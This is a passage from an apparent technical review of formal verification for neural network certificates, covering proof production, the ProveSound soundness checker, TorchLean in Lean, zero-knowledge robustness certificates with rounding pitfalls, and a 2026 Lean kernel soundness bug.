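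*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a verifier that discards a case only after an exact check. The time for one check grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. Each check is therefore fast, and the total time depends mainly on the number of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a whole proof may need a lot of memory even for a small network. It addresses verifiers that first simplify the network. These verifiers must prove both that the simplified network is safe and that this result carries over to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tries to make the proofs smaller, which is possible because the same result can have many proofs.

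Verifiers with probabilistic guarantees do not yet have comparable proofs. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, checking such proofs would require formal libraries for probability theory.

### Proving a method sound for every network

Another approach is to prove once that a method's bounding rules are valid for all networks, so that individual answers don't need their own proofs. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language for describing such rules, in which a certifier takes tens of lines, compared with thousands in existing libraries. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* formalised the language and added ProveSound, a program that checks the rules automatically.

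The description of DeepPoly takes 20 lines. The user first declares that each neuron has a lowest value, a highest value, and a lower and an upper linear bound, and states that the neuron's true value must satisfy all four. The user then gives the rules for computing these bounds for each type of layer, and finally the order in which to process the network.

ProveSound checks one rule at a time. It represents a neuron's inputs by symbols instead of numbers and assumes that their bounds are valid. It then uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the neuron's output can violate the bounds the rule computes. If it cannot, the rule is sound, meaning that it computes valid bounds whenever the input bounds are valid. Applying sound rules layer by layer therefore gives valid bounds for the whole network. The certifier that left out the intercept of the ReLU's upper line would fail this check, because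 Z3 could return x = 2 as a violation.

DeepPoly also substitutes bounds backwards through the network, and the number of steps depends on the network's depth. The user therefore has to supply an invariant, a statement that stays true after every step. For a lower bound, the invariant is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. ProveSound checks that the invariant holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

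ProveSound confirmed that the rules of interval bound propagation, DeepPoly, CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope are sound for the layer types tested. For DeepPoly, the proof took 1.5 seconds for the ReLU, just over three minutes for max pooling over ten values, and about 15 minutes for a layer whose neurons have up to 2,048 inputs. The proofs hold for any number of layers, but only up to the chosen width. The tests covered widths of up to 8,192, or more than 64 million weights per layer.

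The team had randomly inserted the errors that ProveSound caught. It found most of them within a second, though some in the pooling rules took up to half an hour. These tests show that ProveSound can detect faulty rules, but they don't measure how common such faults are in published methods.

The team also verified variants of DeepPoly, including one that stops the backward substitution after two layers and one that reuses stored bounds. Developers often make such changes for speed, and the original pen-and-paper proof may no longer apply. auto_LiRPA's fault with x² came from such an added step, and ProveSound could probably have caught it if the description had included that step.

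ProveSound would have been less useful against auto_LiRPA's fault with the exponential function, sigmoid and tanh. ProveSound's team left sigmoid and tanh out of the verification because checking the rules for those functions may be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case.

### Networks and proofs in Lean

*TorchLean*, by Robert Joseph George and colleagues, works inside Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. Developers usually train and run a network in one program and verify it in another, and the two programs may interpret it differently. *TorchLean* uses a single definition of the network to run it, compute bounds and prove theorems about it.

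TorchLean supports exact and finite-precision arithmetic, as well as interval and linear bound propagation, and it can check certificates of the kind CROWN produces. An outside program that searches for good bounds therefore doesn't need to be trusted, as long as Lean checks the result. TorchLean can also use CUDA to run networks faster on graphics processors. The CUDA code lies outside Lean, and TorchLean marks this boundary explicitly.

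Tobler and colleagues took a similar approach for Lipschitz certifiers with their Dafny-verified program, and Murray did the same with a theory of floating-point certification in Rocq.

### Certificates for secret networks

Checking any of these proofs requires the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets the owner show, without revealing the weights, that a calculation on them gave the claimed result.

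Such protocols use fixed-point arithmetic. With a scale of 100, for instance, 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.33 becomes 33. The program must divide their product, 4,125, by 100 to return to the original scale. If it rounds the result, 41.25, down to 41, the stored value represents 0.41, although the true product is 0.4125. As an upper bound, 0.41 is too low, so the resulting certificate could be false.

Das, Baluta and colleagues (2026), in *Azkaban*, identified this kind of gap in earlier protocols, which ran certification methods designed for real numbers in finite precision without fully accounting for the rounding. The problem is more serious than in ordinary floating-point arithmetic because more precision is lost. Azkaban instead uses interval arithmetic that stays sound on whole numbers, with special procedures for sums of products and for division. It handles fully connected and convolutional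 networks. For certificates of individual fairness, which means that a network treats similar people alike, it reduced total proof time by up to two orders of magnitude compared with the best earlier protocol.

*Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, a zero-knowledge system that certifies local robustness with a whole-number version of CROWN. It appeared a month before the paper on Azkaban, which Das and colleagues believe is also the first zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness. PANDA proves each rounding step by showing that the remainder is at least zero and smaller than the scale. In the example above, the remainder is 25, which lies between 0 and 99. *Certified but Private* also notes that, as with numerically fitted planes, checking an activation function's bounds only at the points in a table does not guarantee that they hold between those points.

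A zero-knowledge certificate applies to the network that the owner committed to when creating the proof. Users still need evidence that they are dealing with that same network. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examines gaps in the assumptions behind such cryptographic certificates.

### What users still have to trust

A proof is useful only if it describes the network and the property accurately. If a program misread a layer when translating a network for a proof checker, as auto_LiRPA once misread average pooling, the checker could accept a valid proof about a different network. Marabou's unrecorded simplification step carries a similar risk.

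Proof tools accept some statements, called axioms, without proof. Tobler and colleagues assume textbook facts, which are harmless, but ProveSound relies on the riskier assumption that any external optimiser a certifier calls returns correct answers. A false axiom can invalidate every result that depends on it. For example, if someone had entered LipSDP's false inequality about pairs of neurons as an axiom, a proof assistant would have accepted the resulting Lipschitz constants.

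ProveSound and the Imandra checker assume that networks calculate with real numbers. Their guarantees do not necessarily hold for a network that rounds, as Murray's counterexamples to certificates from the Dafny-verified program show.

ProveSound verifies a short description of DeepPoly, not the library that people run, and Murray's Python certifier is likewise separate from the Rocq proof. Desmartin and colleagues narrowed the gap between proof and running code by writing and verifying their checker in the same language, though users still have to trust the software that translates and executes it.

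In July 2026, Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted a proof of a false statement. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. The kernel had failed to check part of a complicated type definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report.

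A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, had also accepted the Collatz proof. It checked the part that the kernel skipped, but it had a different bug, which the current version no longer had. A third implementation, lean4lean, is meant to come with a proof of its own correctness, but it had copied the kernel's faulty code, and its proof did not yet cover that part. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity later helped find more errors in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

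The bug is unlikely to affect a robustness proof written in good faith, because the exploit had to bypass Lean's normal front end and send a malformed definition directly to the kernel. But a dishonest developer could do this on purpose, so anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted source should check it with current versions of at least two independently written checkers.
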